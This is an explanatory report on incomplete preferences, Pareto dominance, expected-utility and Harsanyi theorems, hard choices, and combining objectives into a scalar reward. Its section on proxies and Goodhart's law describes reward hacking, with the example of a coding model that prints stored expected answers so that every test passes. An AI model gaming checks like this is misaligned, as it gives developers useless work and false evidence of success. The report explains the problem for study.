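# Incomplete preferences and multi-objective decisions: unranked options, Pareto criteria, minimum requirements and scalar reward

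## Rankings, objectives and rewards: the basic terms

Multi-objective decision making means choosing among options that differ on several aims, such as cost and fairness. Economists and philosophers disagree over whether a rational decision maker must be able to rank every option against every other. Engineers face this question in practice when they train a machine on a numerical reward, because they have to combine everything they care about into one score.

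Sartre (1946), in *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, described a case that philosophers still use. During the Second World War, a student asked him whether to stay with his mother or try to reach England and join the Free French. The student's elder brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, his father leaned towards collaboration, and he was his mother's only consolation. Staying was sure to help her, but only her. Leaving was meant to help a whole nation, but he might wait indefinitely in a Spanish camp on the way, or end up filling in forms in an office. Sartre thought that no moral doctrine could settle the matter, and told him, "You are free, therefore choose". Kant's rule against treating people merely as means, for instance, counts against both options, because the student risks using the soldiers who fight on his behalf if he stays and his mother if he goes.

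There are four common views of how to handle such a conflict. Someone who combines objectives into one number would assign weights to the mother's welfare and the war effort, then recommend the course with the higher total. Someone who accepts unranked options would tell the student that neither course is better, that the two are not equal, and that he may reasonably take either. Someone who uses Pareto criteria, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, would rule out any course that another beats on both objectives and let the student choose among the rest. Someone who sets a minimum on each objective would ask how much care the mother must have and how much the student owes the war effort, then look for a course that meets both minimums.

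### Preference orderings

A preference ordering specifies which options are at least as good as which others, with X ≽ Y meaning "X is at least as good as Y". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the standard definitions of the other relations, which follow from this one. X is better than Y, written X ≻ Y, when X ≽ Y holds but Y ≽ X does not. X and Y are equally good, written X ∼ Y, when both hold, and the decision maker is then indifferent between them. X and Y are incomparable, or unranked, when neither holds.

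Economists usually require an ordering to be transitive and complete. Transitivity means that if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. Completeness means that for any two options, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, so either one is better or they are exactly equal. An ordering can be transitive without being complete. For example, ancestry is transitive because an ancestor of someone's ancestor is also that person's ancestor, but it is incomplete because neither of two cousins is an ancestor of the other.

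If an ordering of a finite list of options is complete and transitive, we can assign each option a number so that better options get higher numbers and equally good options get the same number. This doesn't work for an incomplete ordering, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so they would rank even the pairs that the ordering leaves unranked.

Gaps in a preference ordering are common and often harmless. A person who prefers one of five objects to the other four doesn't need to rank those four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts gaps by how they might close. More knowledge or reflection would close some gaps in exactly one way, so the person would be discovering a ranking she already had. Other gaps could close in several ways, with nothing determining in advance which one. Some gaps may not close at all. For example, a person may be unable to say whether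 she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda go extinct.

Many philosophers call two options "incommensurable" when neither is better and they are not equal. The philosopher Ruth Chang keeps "incomparable" for a narrower condition in which no positive comparison of any kind holds, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses the word the same way. In this report, "incomparable" and "unranked" both have the first, wider meaning.

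### The small-improvement test

A person who prefers neither of two options may simply find them equal. The usual way to rule this out is the small-improvement test. The philosopher Joseph Raz illustrated it with someone who could have a successful career either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. The argument runs as follows:

1. The person judges that neither career is better than the other.
2. Now improve the legal career slightly, say with a little more pay. Call the result Law+. Law+ is better than Law.
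3. Suppose that Law and Music were exactly equal. Since Law+ ≻ Law and Law ∼ Music, transitivity would give Law+ ≻ Music.
4. But the person does not judge Law+ better than Music. A little more pay does not decide between the law and the clarinet.
5. So Law and Music are not equal. Since neither is better either, they are incomparable.

The test works because any improvement, however small, breaks an exact tie. It is older than Raz's example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted at the possibility in 1954, and Duncan Luce published a version for preferences in 1958, crediting it to Howard Raiffa.

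Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, applies the test to Sartre's student. Suppose the student learns that he could contribute slightly more to the fight than he had thought. He would still have no preference, so his two options were not equal to begin with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* notes that some philosophers attribute the whole difficulty to uncertainty about consequences. On their view, the student ought to go if he knew he would make a real difference to the war, and ought to stay if he knew he would make almost none. Wang answers that the choice would remain hard even with accurate forecasts, because the student would still have to decide how much each thing matters. That seems right for the middle range of forecasts, but it does not rebut these philosophers' conclusions about the two extreme cases.

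The test has a weak point in step 3, which depends on transitivity. Someone who is surer of completeness than of transitivity can keep the judgements about the two careers and reject transitivity rather than completeness. There are also independent reasons to doubt transitivity. Suppose there are 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker may call each pair equal, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. If "equal" only means "I cannot tell them apart", equality is not transitive and step 3 fails, so a defender of the test has to use "equal" to mean equal in value.

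A sceptic can also question the judgements themselves, since one career may be better without the person knowing which. Philosophers dispute whether ignorance, vague language or some further kind of comparison explains the pattern the test reveals.

### A relation between options

Incomparability holds between options, not between objectives. Objectives can differ in kind, as liberty and security do, without making options incomparable. In Wang's example, a shopper can have 3 apples and 4 oranges, or 1 apple and 7 oranges. One shopper is indifferent between the bundles, so an extra apple in either would make her prefer that one. Another shopper prefers neither bundle, and still prefers neither when one of them has an extra apple. Only the second shopper's ordering leaves the bundles unranked, even though the fruit is the same for both shoppers.

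A choice between very different objectives can also be easy. Wang imagines choosing between preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake. The two goods have almost nothing in common, but nobody would hesitate to choose the first.

How two options compare also depends on what we are comparing them for. Two careers may be incomparable as sources of purpose, even though one is plainly better for financial security.

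### Four options on two objectives

The table gives the scores of four options on two objectives, to make the four views easier to compare. Higher scores are better.

| Option | Objective 1 | Objective 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 10 |
| D | 3 | 3 |

One option Pareto-dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. B dominates D because it scores 4 on both objectives and D scores 3, and one dominating option is enough to eliminate D. No other pair includes a dominating option. A beats B on objective 1 by 10 to 4 but loses on objective 2 by 0 to 4, and C does the reverse. Neither A nor C dominates D, since each scores 0 on an objective where D scores 3.

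The Pareto frontier is the set of options that no available option dominates, which here are A, B and C. Finding it requires only the order of the scores within each column, so multiplying every score on objective 1 by a hundred would not change it. Nobody has to decide how many points on one objective are worth a point on the other, which is also why three of the four options remain. Weights or minimum scores would rule out more options, but someone has to choose them.

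The options in the table also allow a version of the small-improvement test. An option A+ that scores (10, 1) dominates A, because it matches A on objective 1 and beats it on objective 2. But A+ does not dominate C, nor C A+, because A+ scores higher on objective 1 (10 to 0) and lower on objective 2 (1 to 10). For someone who ranks options by dominance alone, A and C are therefore unranked rather than equal.

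When neither A nor C dominates the other, a decision maker may still firmly prefer A, just as anyone would forgo the cake to prevent the Holocaust. She may also find A and C exactly equal, or incomparable. Wang points out that a Pareto frontier can contain pairs of all three kinds, and that the method for finding it does not separate them. Whether A and C are incomparable for her depends on her whole ordering, which the scores do not determine.

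### Hard choices and tragic choices

A hard choice is a choice between incomparable options, whether or not the stakes are high. Wang's everyday example is choosing between a holiday in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture, and one in Lisbon, which costs less. A traveller who finds these incomparable can toss a coin without embarrassment, but doing so would seem out of place for Sartre's student.

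A tragic choice is one in which every available option violates a serious requirement. Nussbaum (2000), in *The Costs of Tragedy*, distinguishes the "obvious question" of what to do from the "tragic question" of whether any of the alternatives is free from serious moral wrongdoing. The obvious question can have a clear answer even when the answer to the tragic question is "no", because one option may be plainly the least bad even though it wrongs somebody.

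William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice* contains the best-known example. A guard in a Nazi camp tells Sophie that one of her two children will live and she must choose which; if she refuses, both will die. Refusing is clearly the worst option, so part of the ranking is easy. Her reasons for saving each child seem equally strong, which one might call a tie instead of a gap in her ranking, though the choice is tragic either way.

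Moral philosophers call such cases moral dilemmas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a genuine dilemma as a situation in which morality requires a person to do each of two acts, she can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other. Kant, Mill and Ross all assumed that a sound moral theory allows no genuine dilemmas. Some later philosophers defend that assumption by arguing that Sophie is required only to save one child or the other, which she can do. If they are right, her situation is terrible but she does nothing wrong, and the tragic question has a different answer. Sartre's student faces a tragic choice only if he has both a duty to his mother and a duty to fight. If he just has strong reasons on each side, his choice may be hard without being tragic.

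### Rewards, proxies and Goodhart's law

Reinforcement learning trains a machine, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent starts in some state, such as a position on a game board or the text of a conversation so far. It takes an action, which leads to a new state and earns a reward, a single number. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, usually a set of probabilities over the possible actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect over time. The standard formula for this total is the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If we treat a language model's whole response as the action, the policy is the model's probability distribution over responses.

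Designers with several objectives must combine them into that single number. This is called scalarisation, and its most common form is a weighted sum. Wang describes how a self-driving car's planning software does this at every time step. The software computes a cost for each possible path from weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use, then picks the path with the lowest cost. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios. According to Wang, nobody claims that the weights are a defensible ethical judgement about who should bear which risks.

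For many tasks, nobody can write down a formula for the reward, so developers of language models often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict human judgements. People mark the better of two responses to the same request, and training pushes the reward model to give that response the higher score. A common version assumes that a person prefers response x to response y with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))), where r is the reward model's score. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a much higher score for x gives a probability close to 1. The developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

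Such a score is a proxy, a measured quantity that developers optimise in place of what they want. Reward hacking means raising the proxy in ways that do not serve the real aim, or that harm it. Suppose a developer wants working software and rewards a coding model for every test its program passes. A program that prints stored copies of the expected answers would pass every test but be useless on any other input.

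Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the example, passing the tests was good evidence that software worked as long as people wrote programs in the ordinary way, because the easiest way to pass was to solve the problem. But training rewards any program that passes, including kinds that an honest programmer would never have written.

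## The case for one number

Defenders of the one-number view think a single number can describe any rational decision maker's preferences, however many aims she has. They rely mainly on a theorem about choice under risk.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A lottery, in decision theory, is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that if a person's preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms, we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery that yields outcome xᵢ with probability pᵢ is the sum of the terms pᵢu(xᵢ). The first two axioms are completeness and transitivity, which now apply to lotteries. The other two, for any lotteries L, M and N, are:

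- **Continuity.** If L ≽ M ≽ N, there is some probability p at which M is exactly as good as a gamble that yields L with probability p and N otherwise.
- **Independence.** L ≽ M exactly when a gamble between L and N is at least as good as the same gamble with M in place of L, whatever N is.

Completeness and transitivity let us rank the outcomes from worst to best. Suppose a traveller's best outcome is a week in Barcelona, her worst is a week at home, and Lisbon comes in between. We give Barcelona a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. By continuity, some gamble between Barcelona and home must be exactly as good to her as Lisbon for certain. If that gamble gives her a 70% chance of Barcelona, Lisbon has a utility of 0.7.

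Independence extends these numbers to lotteries. If she is offered a coin toss between Lisbon and home, independence lets us replace Lisbon with the gamble she finds equally good, a 70% chance of Barcelona and otherwise home. The toss then gives her a 35% chance of Barcelona and otherwise home. Its expected utility is also 0.35, since 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35. We can in the same way convert every lottery into a chance of Barcelona, and she prefers whichever lottery converts into the larger chance.

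The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves her preferences the same, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. Utility also need not be proportional to money. Someone with $1,000 in savings can refuse to stake it all on a 20% chance of $10,000, which is worth $2,000 on average, and still satisfy all four axioms.

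Continuity and independence have some intuitive appeal. Continuity excludes a lexicographic order, in which a lower-priority objective counts only between options tied on the higher ones. A person who put her own survival above everything else in this way would never cross a road to buy a newspaper. For independence, suppose you pick L or M before a coin is tossed. You get your pick if the coin lands heads and N if it lands tails. Your pick makes no difference after tails, so it seems you should pick whichever of L and M you would rather have after heads.

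Completeness is harder to defend, and the theorem assumes it. One common defence is that a trader could lead an agent with incomplete preferences into a sure loss. Another defence, discussed below, concerns lotteries.

The theorem also does not imply that the traveller calculates anything, or that she cares about only one kind of thing. Someone who values friendship, music and justice for their own sakes can satisfy the axioms, and her utilities then summarise how she trades them off.

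### Harsanyi's theorem

Objectives can be combined into a single number in ways other than a weighted sum. The argument for adding them comes from the economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), which is about how the good of a society depends on the good of its members. The philosopher Hilary Greaves states his three conditions in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. First, for each individual, the ordering of lotteries by how good they are for that individual satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Second, the ordering of lotteries by how good they are overall also satisfies these axioms. Third, the overall ordering respects a Pareto principle: if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone,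 it is better overall. These conditions imply that overall utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, with positive weights.

A small case shows why. Take two people and four outcomes, which give them utilities of (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Let the overall utility of (0, 0) be 0, that of (1, 0) be a, and that of (0, 1) be b. To find the overall utility of (1, 1), compare two coin tosses:

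1. One toss is between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The other is between (1, 1) and (0, 0).
2. Each person has an expected utility of ½ in either toss, so each is indifferent between them.
3. By the Pareto principle, the tosses are equally good overall.
4. The overall ordering also satisfies the axioms, so the expected overall utilities of the tosses are equal: ½a + ½b = ½V, where V is the overall utility of (1, 1).
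5. So V = a + b. The two people's contributions simply add up.

The general proof uses the same idea. The Pareto principle implies that overall utility is a function of the individuals' utilities alone. The expected-utility axioms imply that this function preserves probability-weighted averages, so it must be a weighted sum of those utilities plus a constant.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) applies the theorem to reinforcement learning by putting objectives in place of people, with the caveat that every ordering must use the same probabilities. One person weighing her own objectives meets this condition because she has only one set of probabilities, while members of a committee may disagree about theirs. According to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), small violations of the Pareto principle still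 produce something close to a weighted sum.

Step 3 is the most open to objection. The toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is certain to leave one person worse off than the other, while the toss between (1, 1) and (0, 0) is certain to leave them equal. As Greaves notes, anyone who thinks that equality matters in itself therefore has a principled reason to reject the Pareto principle for lotteries. The economists Peter Diamond and Amartya Sen questioned a different premise, that the overall ordering should satisfy the expected-utility axioms. For example, many people would rather toss a coin to decide which of two equally needy patients gets a single dose of medicine than hand it to one of them. The independence axiom rules out that preference if giving the dose to either patient would be equally good.

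These objections are stronger for people than for objectives. A patient can complain that she had no chance of getting the medicine, but nobody has a similar complaint just because a choice favored comfort over low cost. However, some objectives represent different people's interests, and the objections apply to those just as strongly as they do to people.

### An option that no weights select

A weighted sum can never select option B from the table of four options, even though no other option in the table dominates it and many people would choose it as a sensible compromise. Let w be the weight on objective 1 and 1 − w the weight on objective 2. Option A, with scores of (10, 0), gets 10w. Option C, with scores of (0, 10), gets 10(1 − w). Option B, with scores of (4, 4), gets 4 whatever the weights. Either w or 1 − w is at least one half, so A or C always gets at least 5, which is more than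 B gets.

A defender of the weighted sum can reply that B is a poor compromise if we are allowed to toss a coin. A fair toss between A and C yields an average of 5 on each objective, and (5, 5) dominates B's (4, 4). It is then not a flaw that the weighted sum never selects B.

The reply rests on a general result about convex sets, which contain the whole straight line between any two of their points. When we can mix options by lottery, the average scores we can reach form a convex set. If a point P in this set is undominated, the set contains no points above and to the right of P, since those would beat it on both objectives. Because the set is also convex, we can draw a straight line through P with the whole set on or below it. The slope of the line gives the weights at which P has the highest weighted sum, although one weight may be zero at the ends of some frontiers. For the point (5,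 5), the line runs from A to C and the weights are equal.

The corresponding result for reinforcement learning, stated in *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020), is that if policies can randomise, the policies on the Pareto frontier are exactly those that are optimal for some weighted sum. This helps explain the popularity of weighted sums, which *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) calls the most common method in learning with several objectives.

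An agent that faces the same choice repeatedly may not need to flip a coin. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example with three actions, which earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) at each step. Alternating between the first two actions dominates always taking the third if a reward counts for more than half as much as the same reward one step earlier. By alternating, the agent actually collects a good total on both objectives.

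A single toss yields either (10, 0) or (0, 10), never (5, 5), so the reply works only for someone who cares only about average scores. The *Survey* gives clinical treatment as a case where tossing a coin may be inappropriate. The weighted sum also does not favour the toss over A or C. With equal weights, A, C and every mixture of them score 5, so someone who wants balance has no reason to toss.

A defender has a better answer for the person who wants B. The weighted sum in Harsanyi's theorem is of utilities, but the numbers in the table are only scores. Suppose that, on each objective taken separately, a sure score of 4 is as good as a 60% chance of 10 and a 40% chance of 0. If scores of 0 and 10 have utilities of 0 and 10, a score of 4 has a utility of 6. In utilities, B becomes (6, 6), while the coin toss remains at (5, 5). B now dominates the toss, and it has the highest weighted sum whenever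 w is between 0.4 and 0.6. Designers who add up raw scores skip this conversion, so their mistake is using the wrong units.

Someone else could use the lower of the two scores in each outcome as her utility. B then has a utility of 4, while A, C and the toss each have a utility of 0. She satisfies all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and ranks every option by a single number. But she rejects Harsanyi's Pareto principle, at least if the scores are the utilities for each objective, because she prefers B to the toss even though the toss is better on average for both objectives. The case for one number is therefore stronger than the case for a weighted sum, which also needs the Pareto principle.

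### What gaps cost under uncertainty

Defenders can also use the coin toss to argue against leaving options unranked. Suppose someone considers neither A nor C better than B, but accepts that the toss between A and C is better than B because it has higher averages. She then prefers the toss to B even though it cannot give her anything she considers better than B.

That seems odd. She violates a principle that Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, call "negative dominance", on which one lottery is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. They prove that, given incomparability and some plausible background assumptions, this principle conflicts with a weak Pareto principle for lotteries. If the two columns of the table are the welfare of two people, the toss gives both of them a better prospect than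 B does. The toss is then better than B by the Pareto principle, but negative dominance implies that it isn't.

Someone who uses a weighted sum never faces the conflict. A beats B whenever w is above 0.4, and C beats B whenever w is below 0.6, so for every w, at least one possible result of the toss is better than B.

Tarsney and colleagues treat the conflict as a reason to reject incomparability. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves a related conflict between negative dominance and the independence axiom, but recommends keeping both incomplete preferences and negative dominance, and looking for a decision theory without independence. So a person with unranked options has to give up something plausible, but it need not be incompleteness.

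### Making the trade-off visible

Defenders also make the practical argument that an agent with several objectives has to do something, and whatever it does will favour some objectives over others. The *Survey* assumes that someone always converts the scores into a single utility before acting, even if the conversion is "implicit and hidden" in a person's thoughts. Writing down the weights lets other people see and object to a trade-off that exists either way.

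Explicit weights also expose waste. Suppose a government's roads department spends £2 million on a scheme that will prevent one death, while its health department turns down treatments that would prevent one death for every £500,000 spent. Moving the £2 million to health would prevent four deaths instead of one. Each decision may have seemed reasonable to the officials who made it, and the inconsistency appears only when somebody works out how much each department is paying to prevent a death.

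This argument supports making consistent trade-offs across many decisions more than it supports the claim that the person already had a weight. If a person who has a weight picks A over C, we can infer that w is at least one half. But someone with no settled view of the two objectives could also pick A.

Stating weights can also be harder than choosing between options. The *Survey* describes planners considering a new train line that would make a transport system more efficient but block a beautiful view. They could put a price on the view by measuring the fall in nearby house prices, but they may find it much easier to compare finished plans than to answer hypothetical questions about money and beauty. And other people can inspect the weights only if their owners publish them and explain the units. For example, hardly any passenger has seen the weights in a self-driving car's cost function,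 even though they are explicit to its engineers.

### "Reward is enough"

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), by four researchers at Google's DeepMind, makes the most ambitious claim for a single number in AI. It hypothesises that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving the maximisation of reward. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger needs to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about their location. If this is right, perception, memory and social skill don't each need a separate goal, because an agent that maximises reward in a rich environment will develop all of them.

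The paper's main example is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go. Its reward was 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had worked on openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems. AlphaZero learned all of these together and found new opening sequences. The same method worked for chess and shogi.

Silver and colleagues also say that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk. They regard learning with multiple objectives as a special case of maximising reward, and argue that a solution to the general problem would cover it. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough*.

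AlphaZero is good evidence that complex skills can grow out of a simple reward, but it is little help in understanding conflicting objectives. The rules of Go define winning, so nobody had to decide how to weigh one objective against another. In another example from Silver and colleagues, an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects might learn to navigate, persuade people to help, invent tools and even build a corporation. It would be highly intelligent, but its only goal would still be to collect pebbles. They distinguish their hypothesis from the older "reward hypothesis" that rewards can represent all goals, which Sutton, one of the four, also put forward. Someone could accept that reward is enough to produce intelligence and still doubt that a designer can write her own goals as a reward, especially for tasks that unfold over many steps.

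### Hard choices as ignorance or ties

A defender of complete preferences, who holds that every pair of options has a ranking, can say that some choices are hard because we don't know the right weights. Chang rejects this explanation in *Hard Choices* (2017) but calls it perhaps the most widely accepted one. Philosophers have defended it less often than its popularity would suggest. *Parity versus Ignorance* (2023) aims to supply such a defense, and describes the view as holding that our ignorance of how the options compare can't be resolved.

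A chooser can show the pattern in the small-improvement test even if a complete ranking exists, because she may not know what it is. Suppose the right weight on objective 1 is either 0.45 or 0.55, and she doesn't know which. If it is 0.45, C beats A by 5.5 to 4.5. If it is 0.55, A beats C by the same margin. A+, an improved version of A, scores (10, 1). Its total is 5.05 with the lower weight, which is less than C's, and 5.95 with the higher weight, which is more than C's. The chooser knows that A+ is better than A, but she doesn't know whether either of them is better than C.

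Chang's first reply uses choices on which the chooser is the authority. You taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Adding whipped cream definitely improves the pie, but it still doesn't taste better than the sorbet. There seems to be no hidden fact about which one you are enjoying more. Chang makes the same point about choosing between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches. Her second reply is that we can be certain enough for practical purposes that neither option is better and that they are not equal, just as you can be that you switched off the kitchen lights.

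The dessert example is persuasive but not decisive. Chang allows that our judgements of taste have a margin of error, and says we can make the improvement large enough to exceed it. But a person may be much better at comparing pie with pie than pie with sorbet, so an improvement that is obvious in the first comparison could still fall within the margin of error in the second.

A more awkward problem arises when the chooser has to act. If she thinks the two weights equally likely, A and C each have an expected score of 5, and A+ has 5.5. She should then choose A+ over C without hesitation, even though she doesn't know which is better. So ignorance with definite probabilities explains why she can't say which option is better, but not why a small improvement doesn't settle her choice. A defender can say that she is making a mistake, or that she has no definite probabilities for the weights.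 The second answer brings the gaps back, this time in the preferences that guide her action.

Other hard choices, perhaps including Sophie's, may be ties. That is less plausible in Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. A defender of one number who calls this choice a tie has to say that she should choose the legal career once it pays slightly more, and that she is mistaken if she still hesitates.

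## The case for leaving some options unranked

Suppose someone has carefully compared a career as a lawyer with one as a clarinetist, finds neither better, and would still hesitate if the law paid slightly more. Defenders of incomplete preferences conclude that she doesn't rank the two careers and that she can be perfectly rational in not doing so.

Economists have studied utility theory without the completeness axiom since Robert Aumann's 1962 paper. One reason to drop the axiom is that it requires more than consistency. Transitivity and independence restrict how a person's judgements fit together, so someone who violates them holds conflicting judgements. Having no view on whether losing the pyramids would be worse than losing the panda involves no such conflict. Completeness still requires a person to have a view on this and on every other pair of lotteries, including pairs she will never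 face. Its defenders therefore need a further argument that gaps in her preferences do harm, for instance by letting a trader exploit her.

Someone who leaves some options unranked can still rank many others. The musician who hesitates between a legal career and the clarinet would choose law at ten times the pay, and the clarinet if law paid nothing.

### What a gap is

Philosophers disagree about what the small-improvement test shows. Raz thinks that neither career is better, that they are not equal, and that no other comparison holds between them. Chang thinks that a fourth relation, which she calls parity, can hold when the usual three (better, worse and equal) do not, and that careers on a par are still comparable. Both accounts leave a gap in the ordering, since neither career is at least as good as the other.

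The philosopher John Broome explains the pattern by vagueness. He thinks "better" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does. Suppose the musical career stays fixed while the lawyer's salary rises from nothing to a fortune. Music is better at the lowest salaries and law is better at the highest. Suppose also that the two are incomparable over some range in between. Nobody believes that a single dollar marks the top of this range, so at some salaries it must be vague whether law is better than music or still incomparable with it. Music is certainly not better at those salaries. Broome holds that if Y is not better than X, and it is not definitely false that X is better than Y, then X is better. On this principle, law is better at every borderline salary, so the range has a sharp upper edge after all. Broome concludes that incomparability and vagueness cannot coexist, and that in the middle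 it is vague which career is better.

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023), in *The case for comparability*, also explain the pattern by vagueness, but they reject Broome's principle. They imagine a sculptor soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue. Halfway through, it is vague whether the crown is part of the statue. The original bronze is not heavier than the statue, and it is not definitely false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze, so by the principle the statue is heavier. By the same reasoning, the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue. The statue would then have to include only part of the crown, which is absurd.

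Chang objects that hard choices differ from borderline cases. If a man is borderline bald, we may count him either way, and people who count him differently have no real dispute. But someone torn between two careers can't settle the matter by deciding to count law as better, and friends who rank the careers differently do seem to have a real dispute. Dorr and colleagues answer with a long sequence of careers that gradually improve, alternating between two professions so that no career seems better or worse than its neighbour. For each neighbouring pair, we are inclined to deny that one career is good and the other isn't. If all these denials were true, either every career in the sequence would be good or none would. The same puzzle arises for baldness, because losing one hair never seems to make a man bald. That weakens Chang's contrast, although a career choice still seems to demand more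 thought than a decision about how to use a word.

### The argument that everything is comparable

Dorr and colleagues defend a much more general thesis than completeness. They argue that if two things can be assessed for how funny, healthy or good they are, one is at least as funny, healthy or good as the other, and that the same holds for every comparative expression in ordinary language.

One argument against incomparability starts from everyday inferences, such as "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's paper is better than Taylor's". This inference seems valid, but if the papers could be incomparable, the premise could be true and the conclusion false. The word "not" alone doesn't explain why the inference seems valid, because nobody would argue, "My carburettor is not part of your computer ...".

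Suppose one paper is better written and another more accurate, and someone says the first might be as good as the second. It would be bizarre to ask her why she assumes the two can be compared at all. This counts against an opponent who might say that people who compare two papers take their comparability for granted.

Another argument relies on the principle that anything good is better than anything that isn't good, which the debate calls Strong Monotonicity. It runs as follows:

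1. If some legal career is incomparable with two clarinet careers whose salaries differ by $10, the same should be true of any such pair, because the pros and cons are just as hard to weigh at other salaries.
2. Start with a good clarinet career and cut the salary by $10 at a time until the career is no longer good. At some point a good career, x+, turns into one that isn't good, x.
3. By step 1, some legal career y is incomparable with both x+ and x.
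4. If y is good, it is better than x. If y isn't good, x+ is better than y.
5. So y is comparable with x+ or with x, which contradicts step 3.

Defenders of gaps could reject step 1 and say that no good career is incomparable with one that isn't good. But the same argument applies to very good careers, extremely good ones and the very best. Defenders would have to say that incomparability stops at each of these boundaries too, for no apparent reason.

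*In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) replies to the arguments from Strong Monotonicity. One way to resist the principle is to ask what "not good" means. Suppose a person's values allow any weight between 0.45 and 0.55 on objective 1, and she calls an option good when its weighted total is at least 5. An option that scores (5, 5) totals 5 on every allowed weight, so it is good. Option A, which scores (10, 0), totals between 4.5 and 5.5. If "not good" means falling short of 5 on at least one allowed weight, A is not good. Yet (5, 5) is not better than A on every allowed weight, so Strong Monotonicity fails. If "not good" means falling short on every allowed weight, the principle holds, but A is neither good nor not good. That makes A look like a borderline case, as Dorr and colleagues would expect.

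Vagueness is also a less plausible explanation when even a substantial improvement fails to make one option better than the other. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* examines versions of the test that use such improvements. It concludes that an option with one positive and one negative feature may be neither positive, negative nor neutral overall, whether or not strict incomparability is possible.

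The argument from everyday inferences is strong evidence about the English word "better", but a preference ordering doesn't have to follow English. Dorr and colleagues accept that people can define relations with gaps, as logicians do when they call one claim "at least as strong as" another if the first entails the second. An economist could similarly define "X ≽ Y" to mean that a person is willing to choose X over Y for reasons she endorses. A companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl's *Consequences of comparability* (2021), takes up the small-improvement test for preferences.

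On the vagueness account, even if every pair of careers has a ranking, it can be vague whether a career in law is better for the chooser. She then has no definite ranking to follow and still needs some way to choose.

### Several utility functions in place of one

We can represent an ordering that leaves some options unranked by giving each option several numbers, but not by giving it only one. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) gave the standard result for preferences between lotteries. If we drop completeness and keep the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, with continuity in a suitable form, there is a set of utility functions such that X ≽ Y exactly when X has at least as high an expected utility as Y under every function in the set. X and Y are unranked when X has the higher expected utility under one function and Y has it under another. If the set contains only one function, every pair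 of lotteries is ranked, and the result reduces to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

If the scores serve as utilities, the weights from 0.45 to 0.55 give such a set, with one weighted sum for each weight. Each option's total changes linearly with the weight, so if one option does at least as well as another at both ends of the range, it does so everywhere in between.

| Option | Scores | Total with weight 0.45 | Total with weight 0.55 |
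|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| A+ | (10, 1) | 5.05 | 5.95 |
| A++ | (10, 2) | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| B | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| C | (0, 10) | 5.5 | 4.5 |

A and C are unranked because each has the higher total in one column. A+ is better than A but still unranked with C, as in the small-improvement test. A++ is better than C because it has the higher total in both columns, so a large enough improvement to A will rank it above C. B is worse than both A and C for this person, even though neither dominates it.

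If we widen the set to include every weight from 0 to 1, B is no longer ranked against A or C. Only objective 1 counts at a weight of 1 and only objective 2 at a weight of 0, so X ≽ Y requires X to score at least as high as Y on both. This is the same as ranking by Pareto dominance. Most people's preferences probably lie somewhere between this very cautious ordering and a complete one.

A person with a real gap in her preferences has no correct weight to be uncertain about, so she has no reason to average over possible weights. She could average, as in the previous section, if the choice were hard because she didn't know the correct weight.

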